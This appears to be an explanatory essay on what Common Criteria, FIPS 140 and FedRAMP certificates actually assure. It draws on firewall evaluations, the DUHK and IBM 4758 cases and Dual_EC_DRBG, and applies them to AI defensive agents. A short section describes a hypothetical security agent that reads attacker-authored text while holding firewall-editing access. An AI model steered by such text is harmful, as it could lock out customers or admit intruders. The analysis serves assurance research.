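# What certification schemes for security products reveal about assuring AI defensive agents

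## What does a security certificate claim, and how is it issued?

A security certificate is a formal statement by a recognised body that a named product or service met a named set of requirements. Governments have run schemes for issuing these certificates since the 1980s. Three of the best known are the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for security products such as firewalls; FIPS 140, the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and hold the keys; and FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies. Buyers rely on all three for assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system will do what its maker claims, including under attack. Companies now also sell AI agents that investigate and respond to attacks, and buyers of those agents need the same assurance. Certificates from the older schemes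 state less than most people suppose, and whether those schemes are a good model for assuring AI agents depends on what the certificates do state.

### Why buyers want certificates

A good firewall and a bad one behave alike when nobody is attacking, so customers can't tell which they are buying, though the vendor may know. Economists call this asymmetric information. In *Certification and Evaluation*, Anderson and Fuloria illustrate its effect with George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 used cars for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000, and half are bad and worth $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart might offer $1,500, but owners of reliable cars won't sell at that price, so the price falls towards $1,000 and almost all the cars left on the market are bad. An inspector whom both buyers and sellers trust can solve this problem. Insurers and others devised inspections for steam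 boilers in the nineteenth century, and Underwriters' Laboratories, founded in 1894, did the same for fire doors and extinguishers.

Buying a certified product also saves an American agency the time and money of running its own tests, according to the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP, 2023), which runs the Common Criteria scheme in the United States. Thirty-one nations recognise one another's certificates, so a vendor can often sell a product worldwide after one evaluation.

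Some buyers have to use certified products. On its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tells federal agencies to treat data encrypted by a non-validated module as unprotected plaintext. The National Security Agency's customers assemble layered protection from commercial products on its *CSfC Components List*. To get a product listed, a vendor must build it to an approved set of requirements and have it evaluated under the Common Criteria. Because many vendors would therefore want a certificate even if no customer read it, demand for certificates is weak evidence that buyers find them informative.

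### One firewall's path through the Common Criteria

On 19 September 2024, NIAP certified a family of Palo Alto Networks firewalls running version 11.1 of the company's PAN-OS operating system. A firewall controls which traffic may pass between networks, and these also detect intrusions and run encrypted tunnels between sites.

The process starts with a security target, a document written for the vendor that sets out which functions the laboratory will evaluate and against which threats. In Palo Alto Networks' *PAN OS 11.1 Security Target*, the functions include keeping audit records, authenticating administrators, encrypting their connections and filtering traffic. The company took the requirements from a protection profile, which is a standard set of requirements for one class of product (here, network devices), and from add-on modules for firewalls, tunnels and intrusion prevention.

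The profile sets both the minimum and the maximum requirements, because vendors may not add their own. The evaluation therefore does not examine features outside the profile, however much customers rely on them. For this firewall, those features include policies for decrypting and inspecting encrypted traffic, file and web address blocking, and data leak prevention. Customers may still turn them on, but only the vendor vouches that they work correctly.

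The vendor then chooses and pays an evaluation laboratory. Palo Alto Networks chose Leidos. NIAP's *Validation Report* (2024) describes the testing, which took place between March and July 2024. The evaluators took firewalls as ordinary customers receive them, set them up according to the vendor's guide and ran the tests that the profile prescribes. The certificate covers 35 hardware models and five virtual ones. Leidos tested three of the hardware models, and the virtual series on three host platforms. Palo Alto Networks argues that the rest are equivalent because the models differ in performance but share the same security functions.

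The evaluators marked each step as pass, fail or inconclusive. After a fail or an inconclusive, they told the developer what needed fixing or explaining, and a component passed only when all of its steps had passed. Some of the value of this kind of evaluation may therefore come from flaws that the developer fixes before anything is published.

Leidos also looked for vulnerabilities, at AVA_VAN.1, the lowest of the Common Criteria's five grades of vulnerability analysis. The team searched four public sources of known flaws, most recently two days before the certificate's date, and drew up some of its own hypotheses about possible flaws. It concluded that an attacker with "Basic Attack Potential" could not exploit any remaining vulnerability. NIAP cautions that the evaluators did not specifically search for vulnerabilities beyond "obvious" ones, which take only minimal understanding, skill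 and resources to exploit.

Five validators from the Aerospace Corporation and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory monitored the evaluation on behalf of NIAP, a government body. They reviewed the evaluating laboratory's output and accepted its conclusions. NIAP then issued the certificate and a public validation report. A public summary describes the tests, but the full test report remains proprietary.

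In NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2024), a single page, the agency limits the result to one version of the product in its evaluated configuration, meaning the exact version and settings that the laboratory examined. It adds that the certificate is no endorsement by the US government and carries no warranty. The evaluated configuration here is PAN-OS 11.1.4 in a special restricted mode, and the result also depends on assumptions about the surroundings:

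- Nobody hostile can physically reach the device.
- Administrators are trained, follow the guidance and have no malicious intent.
- Somebody installs updates regularly when the vendor fixes known flaws.

A security certificate is a claim that an accredited laboratory ran a prescribed set of checks on a specific version of a product, in a specific configuration, and found that the listed functions met the listed requirements.

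Certification bodies sometimes make broader claims in their advice to buyers than in the certificates themselves. On its *Common Criteria* page, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which issues Canada's certificates, recommends certified products partly because using them "reduces risk of compromise". This is an empirical claim about what happens to customers, and laboratories don't test it during evaluations. On the same page, the Centre disclaims any warranty and warns buyers not to base their risk assessment on the certificate alone.

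Many certificates carry an evaluation assurance level (EAL), a grade from 1 to 7 that measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. The PAN-OS certificate has no EAL and records only that the product complies with the profile. Under the rules set out with the Common Criteria's *Certified Products* list, other member countries can treat a certificate at level 3 or above as level 2, unless it follows one of the jointly developed profiles.

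### How FIPS 140 and FedRAMP differ

A FIPS 140 validation covers less than a Common Criteria certificate. It applies only to a cryptographic module, whose boundary defines which hardware and software belong to it. The vendor also has less say over the requirements, because the standard sets them at four levels of increasing strictness. The two schemes overlap in practice. For example, the PAN-OS firewall uses cryptographic algorithms that NIST has validated, and customers must run it in a mode consistent with FIPS 140 to stay within the configuration evaluated under the Common Criteria.

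Here too, the vendor contracts with an accredited laboratory. While the laboratory is testing the module, it appears on NIST's *IUT List* (implementations under test), and the government reviewers know little about it. Once the test report arrives, the module moves to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, where it waits until the laboratory has paid a fee and a reviewer is free. Reviewers from NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then send comments, which the laboratory answers. The wait for review can be the longest part of the process. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, an independent record of NIST's list, an Intel module waited 250 days from June 2025 for its review to begin, then took another 91 days to reach the final stage in May 2026.

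A validated module normally stays on NIST's active list for five years. More than 1,000 modules were active in April 2026, out of more than 5,000 validated since the programme began. If NIST revokes a validation, agencies must stop using the module. If a validation expires, the module moves to a historical list, and agencies can keep it in existing systems but not put it into new ones. NIST planned to move modules validated under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, to that list after 21 September 2026.

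FedRAMP, which the US government set up in 2011, covers cloud services in operation. In its long-standing form, a cloud provider writes a security plan describing how its system meets controls from a catalogue that NIST maintains. The controls cover technology, staff, procedures and physical sites. An accredited assessor, usually hired by the provider, checks them and tries to break into the system. An official at a federal agency then reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk on that agency's behalf. Other agencies can use the same documents to make their own decisions. Afterwards the provider has to keep scanning its systems, report what it finds and undergo a new assessment every year. Unlike a Common Criteria certificate, which records a finding about a product, a FedRAMP authorisation records an official's decision to accept the documented risks of using a service.

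### From the Ware Report to the Common Criteria

That idea, of an official who answers for the system and decides whether it is safe to operate, is older than any of the three schemes. In 1970 a task force of the US Department of Defense, under Willis Ware, reported on how to protect classified information in computers that many people shared. The Ware Report proposed three checks:

- **Design certification** establishes that the safeguards built into the hardware and software work as intended and together provide acceptable protection.
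- **Installation certification** establishes that those safeguards are present and working in the equipment as installed, and that the organisation's procedures and management support them.
- **Recertification** repeats some of the testing at intervals, after malfunctions and after changes to the system.

Under the Ware Report's scheme, the testers act for the head of the agency that operates the computer. The Department of Defense took a similar approach in the 1980s with its evaluation standard, the Orange Book, which sorted systems into classes by how carefully their makers had engineered the protection of classified data. Engineers at a centre within the National Security Agency examined each product themselves, and at the higher levels, Anderson and Fuloria write, they made rigorous attempts to break in. But a vendor needed a government sponsor to get into the queue, an evaluation often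 took two to three years, and certified products lagged well behind the market. Schafer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* that the Orange Book's seven classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers, though many of the people who wrote it thought the principles would also apply to networks and databases.

European governments instead used their own criteria, ITSEC, under which government laboratories kept only the highest levels of evaluation. Commercial laboratories, paid by vendors and regulated by the state, did the other evaluations. After the Cold War this model prevailed in the Common Criteria, which also introduced the protection profile. The authorities hoped for more certified products, in more fields, at lower cost. Anderson and Fuloria see a drawback in that flexibility, because whoever writes a profile can now choose to emphasize the developer's process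 over resistance to attack.

Of Ware's checks, only design certification survived intact. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) observed that the Orange Book, FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria are all forms of it. They can establish that a product is able to provide some protection, but without a check on the installation, it is hard to know whether a particular customer gets that protection.

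The PAN-OS certificate supports their point about installation. NIAP's report lists as assumptions the conduct of administrators and the physical safety of the device, which Ware wanted somebody to inspect. The evidence on recertification is a little more mixed. Common Criteria certificates are now archived after five years unless the vendor has their validity extended, but flaws can be found sooner. In May 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned users of a certified version of NetScaler, a Citrix product that manages traffic to applications, about a vulnerability. It advised them to install a later version, which it noted had no certificate. NIAP spares its customers the choice between a patched product and a certified one by treating a product with the vendor's patches as still in its evaluated configuration, up to a set maintenance date. However, the certificate then covers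 code that the laboratory never examined.

Murdoch and colleagues did not include FedRAMP among the schemes they named. It has elements of all three checks, at least on the provider's side, because it covers staff and procedures and requires yearly reassessment. How an agency sets up and uses the service is still largely up to the agency.

### Three questions a certificate may answer

Ware's checks concern when in a system's life someone examines it. What the examiner is trying to find out matters just as much. An examiner can check whether the vendor's documents are complete, including a specification, a user guide and a procedure for handling reported flaws. An examiner can also test whether the listed functions work, for instance whether a firewall drops a packet that its rules forbid. A third kind of examination tests whether an attacker can get through, which is what most buyers want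 to know.

A yes to one of these questions implies little about the others. A product with perfect manuals can have a broken filter. Even if the filter passes every prescribed test, the product's web server can have a flaw that lets an intruder take over the whole device. Functional tests can miss such a flaw because they check that the product does what it should, not what else an attacker could get it to do.

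The PAN-OS evaluation addressed all three, but unevenly. NIAP's report lists eight assurance requirements. Six concern documents and the developer's procedures, one calls for independent testing of the functions, and one is the survey of vulnerabilities. The number of requirements is a poor measure of effort, since the functional tests alone took months. On resistance to attack, though, the certificate shows only that evaluators who searched public sources and tried some ideas of their own found nothing that an attacker of basic ability could use, and attackers who break into government networks are often much more skilled.

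### AI defensive agents

The products in these schemes mostly carry out rules that a person has set. An AI defensive agent is an AI system that uses tools to investigate or respond to security threats, with some freedom to act without a person's approval. Three things define any particular agent: what it reads, which determines who can influence it; the tools it can use, which determine how much damage it can do; and the actions it may take alone, where nobody catches a mistake beforehand.

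Several large vendors sell such agents. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent sorts the emails that employees report as suspicious. CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI judges whether detections on a customer's computers are genuine, and Google offers an agent that gathers evidence about an alert and gives a verdict. These tasks are mainly investigative, and mistakes matter more when an agent can also change the network it protects.

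A hypothetical company has given its agent that power. The agent receives alerts from security software on employees' computers and reads whatever comes with them, including log entries, file names and the text of emails. It can search the company's logs, isolate a computer by cutting it off from the network, and edit firewall rules. It may isolate a laptop or block an outside address on its own, but it needs an analyst's approval to isolate a server or delete an existing firewall rule.

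If the agent misjudges a laptop, one employee loses an afternoon, but a bad firewall rule could shut out customers or, worse, let an intruder in. Some of the text the agent reads comes from outside the company, and an attacker may have written it. Suppose the firewall is the one Leidos tested. The agent edits the firewall's rules through an administrator account, and the certificate holds only if administrators are trained, follow the guidance and mean no harm.

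## Why were certified firewalls still broken into?

A firewall can hold a valid certificate and still have an exploitable flaw, even if nobody made a mistake in the evaluation. NIAP's certificate for PAN-OS 11.1 covers one version of the software, one group of settings and the functions in the protection profile. An attacker can exploit whatever version and settings the customer uses, and anything else the vendor shipped. A break-in can therefore be the evaluation's fault only if the certified version had the flaw, the evaluation covered the flawed function, and the evaluated settings left that function switched on.

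### What a firewall evaluation tests

In NIAP's validation report on PAN-OS 11.1, the firewall has two parts. The data plane handles traffic passing through the firewall. The control plane lets administrators configure the firewall through a website, a command line or an interface for other programs.

The protection profile for network devices covers data that starts or ends at the device, such as administrators' sessions and audit logs, but not traffic that passes through it. Customers buy firewalls to control that traffic, so Palo Alto Networks also claimed conformance to an add-on module for firewalls. Under that module, Leidos tested whether the device enforces the rules an administrator sets.

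On the control plane, users must log in before they can manage anything. The firewall can lock out a user after too many failed attempts and end idle sessions, and it verifies updates before accepting them. Leidos tested these functions itself. An evaluation like this may include none of the vendor's own testing. When NIAP certified version 9.20 of Cisco's ASA (Adaptive Security Appliance) firewall software on the 4200 Series in January 2025, the rules required no evidence that Cisco had tested the product, according to NIAP's *Cisco ASA 9.20 on Firepower 4200 Series Validation Report* (2025).

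Leidos's search for known flaws in PAN-OS covered hardware more thoroughly than software. The search terms that NIAP lists include 28 processors, eight protocols and many variations on the product's name, but only two pieces of software: PAN-OS 11.1 itself and NGINX, a widely used web server. The evaluators used the exact version of NGINX in their search, but customers can't repeat that search because Palo Alto Networks considers the version proprietary.

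A search like this finds only flaws that have already been published. The evaluators did not have to look much further, because NIAP limited the ASA evaluation to "obvious" vulnerabilities, as it did for PAN-OS. Both reports also exclude vulnerabilities that affect security objectives the vendor never claimed. A flaw that takes a skilled researcher weeks to find could therefore go undetected even when everyone followed the rules.

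### Functions outside the evaluation

Evaluation documents exclude functions in two ways, and the difference matters to customers. Some functions must stay off. Others may stay on, but nobody independent has examined them. Palo Alto Networks puts both kinds in a single list for PAN-OS 11.1:

| Function | Allowed in the evaluated configuration? | Independently tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Management over HTTPS or SSH, which are encrypted | Yes | Yes, as far as the requirements go |
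| Management over Telnet or plain HTTP, which expose passwords | No | No |
| Web address filtering, file blocking, decryption of traffic for inspection | Yes | No |

A customer who turns on web address filtering is running code that the laboratory did not evaluate, yet the firewall stays in its evaluated configuration and is still formally certified. That customer is more likely to be misled than one who found a way to turn on Telnet, which would clearly take the firewall out of that configuration.

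Cisco's firewalls have similar exclusions. In February 2023, NIAP certified version 7.0 of Firepower Threat Defense (FTD), another Cisco firewall product. Text that sec-certs extracted from the validation report describes clustering, which makes several firewalls work as one, as untested and out of scope. The text also refers to a table of services that the evaluated configuration disables. For ASA 9.20, clustering is out of scope too, along with a policy management tool, filtering of non-IP traffic, and a feature that notifies customers of critical events. NIAP gives the same reason for each of these exclusions, that the function's use is beyond the scope of the evaluation. This reason is circular, and a buyer cannot learn from it whether the function is risky.

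These boundaries are drawn in documents, and the software may not enforce them. If an untested function runs on the same device with the same privileges as the tested ones, an attacker who gets in through it may be able to control the tested functions even if they all work correctly. The attacker could then change the firewall's rules or read its logs.

### Windows without a disk

The Windows NT operating system is an older and more extreme example. Its evaluation applied to diskless workstations, which Anderson and Fuloria describe as useful essentially only as thin clients, meaning terminals that depend on a server for storage and most of their work. An organisation that installed Windows NT on ordinary computers with disks was therefore using it in a configuration that the certificate did not cover. Anderson and Fuloria write that many software vendors obtained evaluations that were valid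 only for unrealistically stripped-down configurations.

They also mention Windows Server 2003, which was certified at EAL4+ in February 2008, after its second service pack. Researchers and others later identified several vulnerabilities in it. This is weaker evidence against certification than the Windows NT case. Any large operating system will turn out to have some flaws, so a few later discoveries don't show that the evaluators did their work badly. Judging their work would require knowing how many flaws they had already found, or how the product compared with similar uncertified products. With Windows NT, anyone who read the scope on the day of certification could have seen that it did not match how customers used the product.

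Vendors have some reason not to dwell on such limits. Oracle had several products evaluated under the Common Criteria and, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, advertised its products as "unbreakable". Others soon found vulnerabilities in them, and the company got bad publicity. Anderson and Fuloria report that senior Oracle staff nonetheless maintained that the campaign had been a huge sales success.

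### Was the flaw inside the evaluation?

It can be hard to tell whether a flaw falls within the scope of an evaluation, even with the documents to hand. One example is CVE-2026-0257, an authentication bypass in PAN-OS. Intruder, which tracks vulnerabilities, locates it in the GlobalProtect portal and gateway, the parts of the firewall that let employees connect from outside over a virtual private network (VPN). An attacker can use it to open an unauthorised VPN connection, but only if the customer has enabled a certain kind of login cookie and configured digital certificates in a particular way.

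In the security target for version 11.1, Palo Alto Networks treats GlobalProtect as a trusted product outside the firewall and claims only that communication between the two is secure. But the vulnerable code is in PAN-OS, and the flaw concerns who can open a connection, so a laboratory could test the encryption, find nothing wrong, and still miss it. The code probably counts as part of the certified product but performs a function that the requirements barely cover.

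The flaw would count as a failure of the 2024 certificate only if version 11.1.4 contained it and the restricted mode that the certificate requires allowed the vulnerable settings. Calling it a break-in would also require evidence that attackers had used the flaw against such a firewall. Evaluation documents can help show whether the restricted mode allows those settings, but only the vendor's notice or a separate test can establish which versions are affected. Evidence of attacks has to come from victims, vendors or investigators.

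The ASA documents are similarly unclear about remote access. NIAP's report lists VPN connections from users' computers among the channels that the firewall protects, and says they may use either of two encryption protocols, IPsec or TLS. Its more detailed description of VPN tunnels mentions only IPsec. The report also excludes the software on the user's computer from the evaluation. A customer who heard of a flaw in remote access over TLS would have to check each requirement in the security target to find out whether anyone had tested the function.

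For other flaws, it would be much easier to tell whether the certification covers them. Suppose that an outsider could reach the management website of a PAN-OS firewall and become an administrator without logging in. The evaluation's scope includes the website and the requirement that every user log in before managing the device. If version 11.1.4 had such a flaw in its evaluated mode, it would not meet the certified requirements. The evaluation could still have missed the flaw, because a test of the login page does not cover the many possible ways around it.

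### The dilemma of patching

Once the vendor has fixed a flaw, the customer can keep the firewall that the laboratory examined, which has a known hole, or install the patch, which makes the firewall safer but contains code that the laboratory has never examined. Anderson and Fuloria list this among the standing problems of the Common Criteria, which they consider badly suited to products with regular upgrades, such as operating systems that are patched monthly.

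The report on PAN-OS shows both sides of the dilemma. NIAP writes that the evaluation covers only the named version, "and not any earlier or later versions released or in process", yet it still counts a patched firewall as certified until the maintenance date. This is sensible, because doing otherwise would discourage patching, but it is an administrative decision, not a finding about the new code. Customers rely on the vendor not to break a tested function while fixing something else.

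They may have some grounds for doing so. The PAN-OS evaluation included a requirement on how the vendor handles reported flaws. The requirements that sec-certs extracted for FTD 7.0 don't include it, so a customer can't assume that every firewall certificate involves such a check.

Assurance maintenance is the formal process for updating a certificate, in which the certification body publishes a report that extends the certificate to a changed product. IPA's *認証製品リスト* (2026), a list of certified firewalls and similar products from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, includes several examples. The American scheme certified version 11.1 of a Trellix intrusion prevention system in May 2024 and extended the certificate to "11.1 Update 7" nine months later. In Germany, a certificate for the genuscreen 8.0 firewall was extended to a later patch level after seven months. Vendors can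 also use maintenance to add hardware. Versa Networks' 2025 maintenance entry added six models while keeping the same main software version.

The dates show how far maintenance lags behind patching. If a vendor releases a fix every month, a customer who waits for a maintenance report could be running a firewall with many months of published flaws. Maintenance eventually extends the certificate to the patched version, but it can't help a customer decide what to do on the day a fix comes out.

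Short certificate lifetimes put pressure on vendors to return regularly for evaluation. The American certificate for PAN-OS 11.1 runs for two years, from 19 September 2024 to 19 September 2026, according to sec-certs. FTD 7.0 also had two years, and ASA 9.20 on the 4200 Series has slightly less, ending on 14 December 2026. A French certificate for Apple Pay on a MacBook runs for five years from March 2023. Two years is still a long time for software that changes every few weeks, and vendors can have the period extended. The NSA's list of approved components includes a Curtiss-Wright hardware encryption product that NIAP certified in April 2024, and its certificate received a maintenance extension exactly two years later. How much a customer can learn from such an extension depends on how closely anyone has examined what changed in the meantime.

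Sometimes the evaluated configuration goes out of date. One certificate covers a virtual version of ASA 9.20 running on ESXi 7.0, a VMware product that hosts virtual machines. The NSA, which requires certificates, tells customers to run the firewall on ESXi 8.0 instead, which takes them outside the configuration that the laboratory examined. The policy on patches treats the changed product as the evaluated one, but here customers have to record the departure by submitting a request to deviate from the rule on evaluated configurations.

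### Grades or profiles

American certificates for firewalls no longer carry an EAL. In IPA's list, the American entries are marked "PP Compliant", meaning the product complies with a protection profile, while many entries from other countries have a grade such as EAL4+. Some products have both kinds of certificate. Between January and March 2025, NIAP issued six certificates for version 7.4 of Cisco's FTD on different hardware, all for compliance with profiles. On 23 March, the Dutch scheme certified FTD 7.4 at EAL4+, together with its management software and Cisco's remote access program.

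Profiles address a weakness in EALs, which describe how deeply evaluators examined a product but not which functions they covered. Evaluators may have examined different functions in two EAL4 firewalls, because each vendor could choose which functions to include in its security target and had an incentive to leave out weak ones. A mandatory profile removes much of that choice. Every network device has to meet the same core requirements, and laboratories follow the same written tests, so a pass means roughly the same thing for each product.

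Another advantage of common tests is that once NIAP fixes a problem in one, later evaluations against the same profile or module can use the improved test. In its security target, Palo Alto Networks lists 15 technical decisions by NIAP that bear on the profile and modules it used. One clears up an ambiguity in the tests for SSH, the encrypted protocol that administrators use for the command line, and another changes the firewall tests that deal with conflicting rules.

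The danger is that everyone passes the same inadequate test. Anderson and Fuloria give the example of high-security door locks. The American standards required a lock to resist picking for a certain time, but did not mention another technique that opened most of the high-security locks on the market. In their view, the vendors had in effect written the standards and chosen threats they could deal with fairly easily. They see a similar pervasive problem in the Common Criteria, where tests cover what the vendor wants tested rather than what the customer needs. With a profile, whoever writes it chooses the tests instead of a single vendor. This helps only if the writers are more willing than the vendor to include attacks that products might fail.

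Uniformity also limits vendors who could do better, because they are not allowed to add requirements to the network device profile. The PAN-OS evaluation stopped at AVA_VAN.1. IPA lists German certificates at AVA_VAN.4 for genuscreen 8.0 and at AVA_VAN.5, the highest grade, for a firewall called secunet wall. These grades do not show that the German products have fewer flaws. But a German buyer can look for a certificate that gives evidence of resistance to a capable attacker, which an American profile certificate at AVA_VAN.1 does not provide.

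### What the schemes did well

Firewall evaluations work best when a requirement is precise and testers can check it the same way every time. For example, testers check encrypted protocols against detailed requirements, and the evaluated configuration rules out unencrypted protocols for management. This protects customers from some old, avoidable mistakes, such as sending an administrator's password across a network in readable form. Few customers have the equipment or patience to run such tests on every firewall they consider.

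It is harder to tell how many mistakes the laboratories catch, because the public record consists mostly of final results. NIAP tells readers of the ASA report to assume that every step received a passing verdict. If Cisco had to fix something during the evaluation, that would count as a success for the evaluation, but the final verdicts wouldn't show it.

The most convincing use of firewall certificates is in the National Security Agency's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme, which does not rely on them alone. The NSA lists both PAN-OS 11.1 and ASA 9.20 as components for its layered protection of classified information. For some technologies, it insists that the evaluation include requirements that NIAP treats as optional. It also considers factors that a laboratory does not test, including the vendor's supply chain, foreign ownership and past willingness to fix vulnerabilities.

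The vendor also signs an agreement to fix vulnerabilities "in a timely fashion". The phrase is vague, but the obligation continues after the laboratory has finished its work, which is when customers need it. Vendors have some reason to comply, because the NSA may reject the next product from a vendor that is slow to repair an earlier one.

Layers help because an attacker has to defeat more than one of them. Suppose each of two layers has a one in ten chance of containing a flaw that a given attacker can use. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both layers fail is one in a hundred. If both layers contain the same faulty encryption library, that chance could be as high as one in ten, and the second layer would add almost nothing.

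For this reason, the NSA originally wanted the layers to come from different manufacturers. It now also accepts two layers from one company if the company documents how they differ in code, cryptographic libraries, hardware and development teams, and the code differs significantly. For instance, Samsung is approved to supply both the platform and file encryption on certain Galaxy devices. The NSA reviews the evidence of independence itself because two separate certificates would not show whether the products share a weakness.

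## How did validated cryptographic modules leave keys unprotected?

A faulty encryption library weakens every product that contains it, so the US and Canadian governments have validated cryptographic modules separately since 1995, under FIPS 140. Researchers have still repeatedly found ways to get at the keys in products with validated modules. The evaluation of the IBM 4758, a security card for banks, did not cover the software that exposed the keys, and the same was apparently true of a group of encrypted USB drives. In the DUHK case, vendors described a dangerous design in public documents, and their modules passed validation anyway. NIST itself had approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that may contain a backdoor.

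### What FIPS 140 checks

The requirements cover about a dozen areas, of which algorithms, self-tests, key handling and physical protection matter most here. A module must use NIST-approved algorithms and implement them correctly. It must test itself, and it must not output data during a self-test or after an error. It must also control who can enter keys. Testers check this by entering a key in a role that has permission, then trying in a role that does not and confirming that the module rejects the key. For hardware, they also check physical defences, for instance by trying to peel off a tamper-evident sticker without leaving a trace.

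*Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) sorts these checks by the evidence they need. Testers run the module for some and read its source code for others, but many checks depend on the vendor's documents. In one, the tester confirms only that the vendor has supplied all the required documents, and other checks cover their accuracy. When the evidence is in a vendor's internal design documents, the government reviewers require only the laboratory's assurance that it did the work. The standard also has a section on non-invasive attacks, in which an attacker learns a key by measuring, for example, how much power a chip uses. NIST and its Canadian partner do not yet enforce that section, although EUCLEAK, a flaw in certified security chips, allowed this kind of attack.

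Algorithm testing is probably the strongest part of the scheme. The tester feeds the module a set of inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Code that skips a step or mishandles an unusual input will usually produce a wrong output, and the comparison exposes it even if the tester knows little about cryptography. Without such tests, two devices from one manufacturer could share a mistake and communicate for years without anyone noticing. NIST has already automated this testing. Celi and colleagues give no figures on how many errors the tests catch, so the case for algorithm testing is based on how the tests work, not on measured results.

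However, an algorithm test cannot show where a key came from or who can make the module use it. That access depends heavily on the module boundary. Keys usually stay inside the boundary, and software outside it sends the module requests to encrypt or decrypt data. The module may carry out every command correctly and still expose its secrets, because the wrong person can issue a command or because several harmless commands can be harmful in combination.

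### Software outside the boundary

Banks used the IBM 4758 card to store keys and restrict what their staff could do with them. Its hardware earned level 4, the highest in FIPS 140. According to Murdoch and colleagues, layers of tamper-detecting mesh, epoxy resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors protected the keys from physical attack. The evaluators examined these protections and the card's core software, but not the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the IBM software that ran on the card and enforced the banks' rules.

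IBM designed the CCA so that no single person could extract the most sensitive keys. To work with older equipment, the software still supported an obsolete cipher whose keys were short enough for a computer to guess. A rule was supposed to stop anyone from exporting a strong key encrypted with a weak one. In 2001 Mike Bond, one of Murdoch's co-authors, published a way to bypass the rule using the software's own commands, without breaching the tamper protection.

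Bond's attack did not need to defeat the hardware, so it does not show that the level 4 grade was wrong. But banks had bought the card for the rules as well as the mesh. The Ware Report had warned in 1970 that tests might not be able to show that the boundary between certified and uncertified parts of a system was sound. In November 2026, NIST was reviewing a newer IBM module called the "4770-001 CCA Hardware Security Module". The name suggests that IBM may have brought the CCA inside the boundary this time, but does not confirm it.

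The USB drives had a simpler flaw, in the program that ran on the user's computer and checked the password. An attacker who tampered with that program could unlock the drive without knowing the password, as Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* explains. The drives encrypted files with AES, a strong algorithm, and the German security firm SySS found nothing wrong with the encryption. At least three of the affected models, from SanDisk and Verbatim, had FIPS 140-2 validations.

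NIST's first analysis, in 2010, was that the fault appeared to lie in the software authorising decryption, not in the module NIST had certified. This is only partly convincing, because the drive accepted the same authorisation whatever the password. The hardware was arguably also at fault for trusting a program that an attacker could alter. When Route Fifty reported the story, the manufacturers had issued updates, but nobody had revoked the certificates and NIST was still investigating whether to change its process.

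SanDisk and Verbatim sold the validated models as "FIPS Edition" drives, and a customer could easily have assumed that the validation covered everything needed to keep the files secret. Several unvalidated models had the same vulnerability, so the validated ones were no safer in this respect.

Products can also contain a validated module and fail to use it. Green (2017), drawing on experience at the networking company Aruba, called this common in *Crypto*. In one case, developers had installed a validated library but never switched on its validated mode. In another, a product included a certified random number generator, but the developers forgot to use it for a key that protects Wi-Fi broadcasts. A FIPS review would not have found this second mistake, because the code was outside the module. The product had also passed a Common Criteria evaluation at EAL4+ despite the flaw. Green expected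 further certification tests to catch the library in the wrong mode, but thought only a security audit of the source code was likely to find the forgotten generator.

### A flaw in the public documents

Modules make keys from random numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. For decades, X9.31 was one of the few random number generators that NIST approved. It combines the current time with a fixed secret key of its own. In 1998, John Kelsey and others pointed out that an attacker who learned this key and saw a little of the generator's output could reconstruct the rest. NIST nevertheless published specifications for the generator that did not explain how to create the key or warn vendors to make it unpredictable.

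Cohney, Green and Heninger (2018), in *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations* (a different Green), looked for products in which the key was the same in every copy. They called the problem DUHK, for "Don't Use Hard-coded Keys". They didn't start by taking products apart. A vendor that wants a FIPS validation has to publish a security policy, which describes how the module handles its keys, so they read the policies of 288 vendors:

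| What the vendor wrote about the generator's key | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 |
| A method that the researchers counted as safe | 149 |
| A fixed key, or wording that suggested one | 12 |

The 12 vendors had 40 product lines between them. One vendor wrote that the key was "Hard-coded in the module", and Cisco described it as "statically stored in the code".

These documents did not prove that all 12 were exploitable. One vendor kept the key in tamper-proof memory, where an attacker would struggle to reach it. Another, BeCrypt, replied that its only fixed key was for self-tests, and Cisco could no longer find the source code. The researchers could obtain the software of only one product, version 4 of Fortinet's FortiOS, which runs firewalls and VPN gateways. It had a fixed key, which they used to decrypt VPN traffic in seconds. They also found more than 25,000 vulnerable devices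 on the public internet. Heninger told Threatpost, in *DUHK Attack Exposes Gaps in FIPS Certification*, that such an attack would interest nation states but not unskilled attackers.

Algorithm testing could not have caught this, because a generator with a fixed key gives the right output for that key and so passes. Fortinet's fixed key was a sample value that NIST had published for testing the algorithm. Running the finished product and studying its output would not have helped either, because the output looks random to anyone without the key.

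But Cohney and colleagues argue that the laboratories should have noticed the problem in the vendors' own descriptions, which they had. NIST told the researchers that the issues included the laboratories' skills and workload, and the conflict of interest that arises when vendors pay for testing. The laboratories have a partial defence, because no requirement ruled out a fixed key, and an evaluator who spotted one would have had to base any objection on a research paper. Fortinet's policy also described the key only as "generated external to the module", so an evaluator would have had to ask what that meant.

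Outsiders can now automate some of this reading. *Insights from Automated Large-Scale Analysis of FIPS 140 Certificates* (Janovsky, 2024) describes how the sec-certs project searches security policies for risky settings, such as X9.31. Deeper analysis is difficult because vendors write the policies as free text in PDF files, so Janovsky urged NIST to replace the PDFs with a machine-readable format.

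### A suspect generator on the approved list

A laboratory could have followed every rule and still passed the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST included it in a 2006 standard meant to modernise random number generation. The generator's output depends on published constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret that makes the output predictable. Daniel Brown noted in 2006 that the argument for the generator's security assumed one constant was random. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson then pointed out that the design allowed a backdoor.

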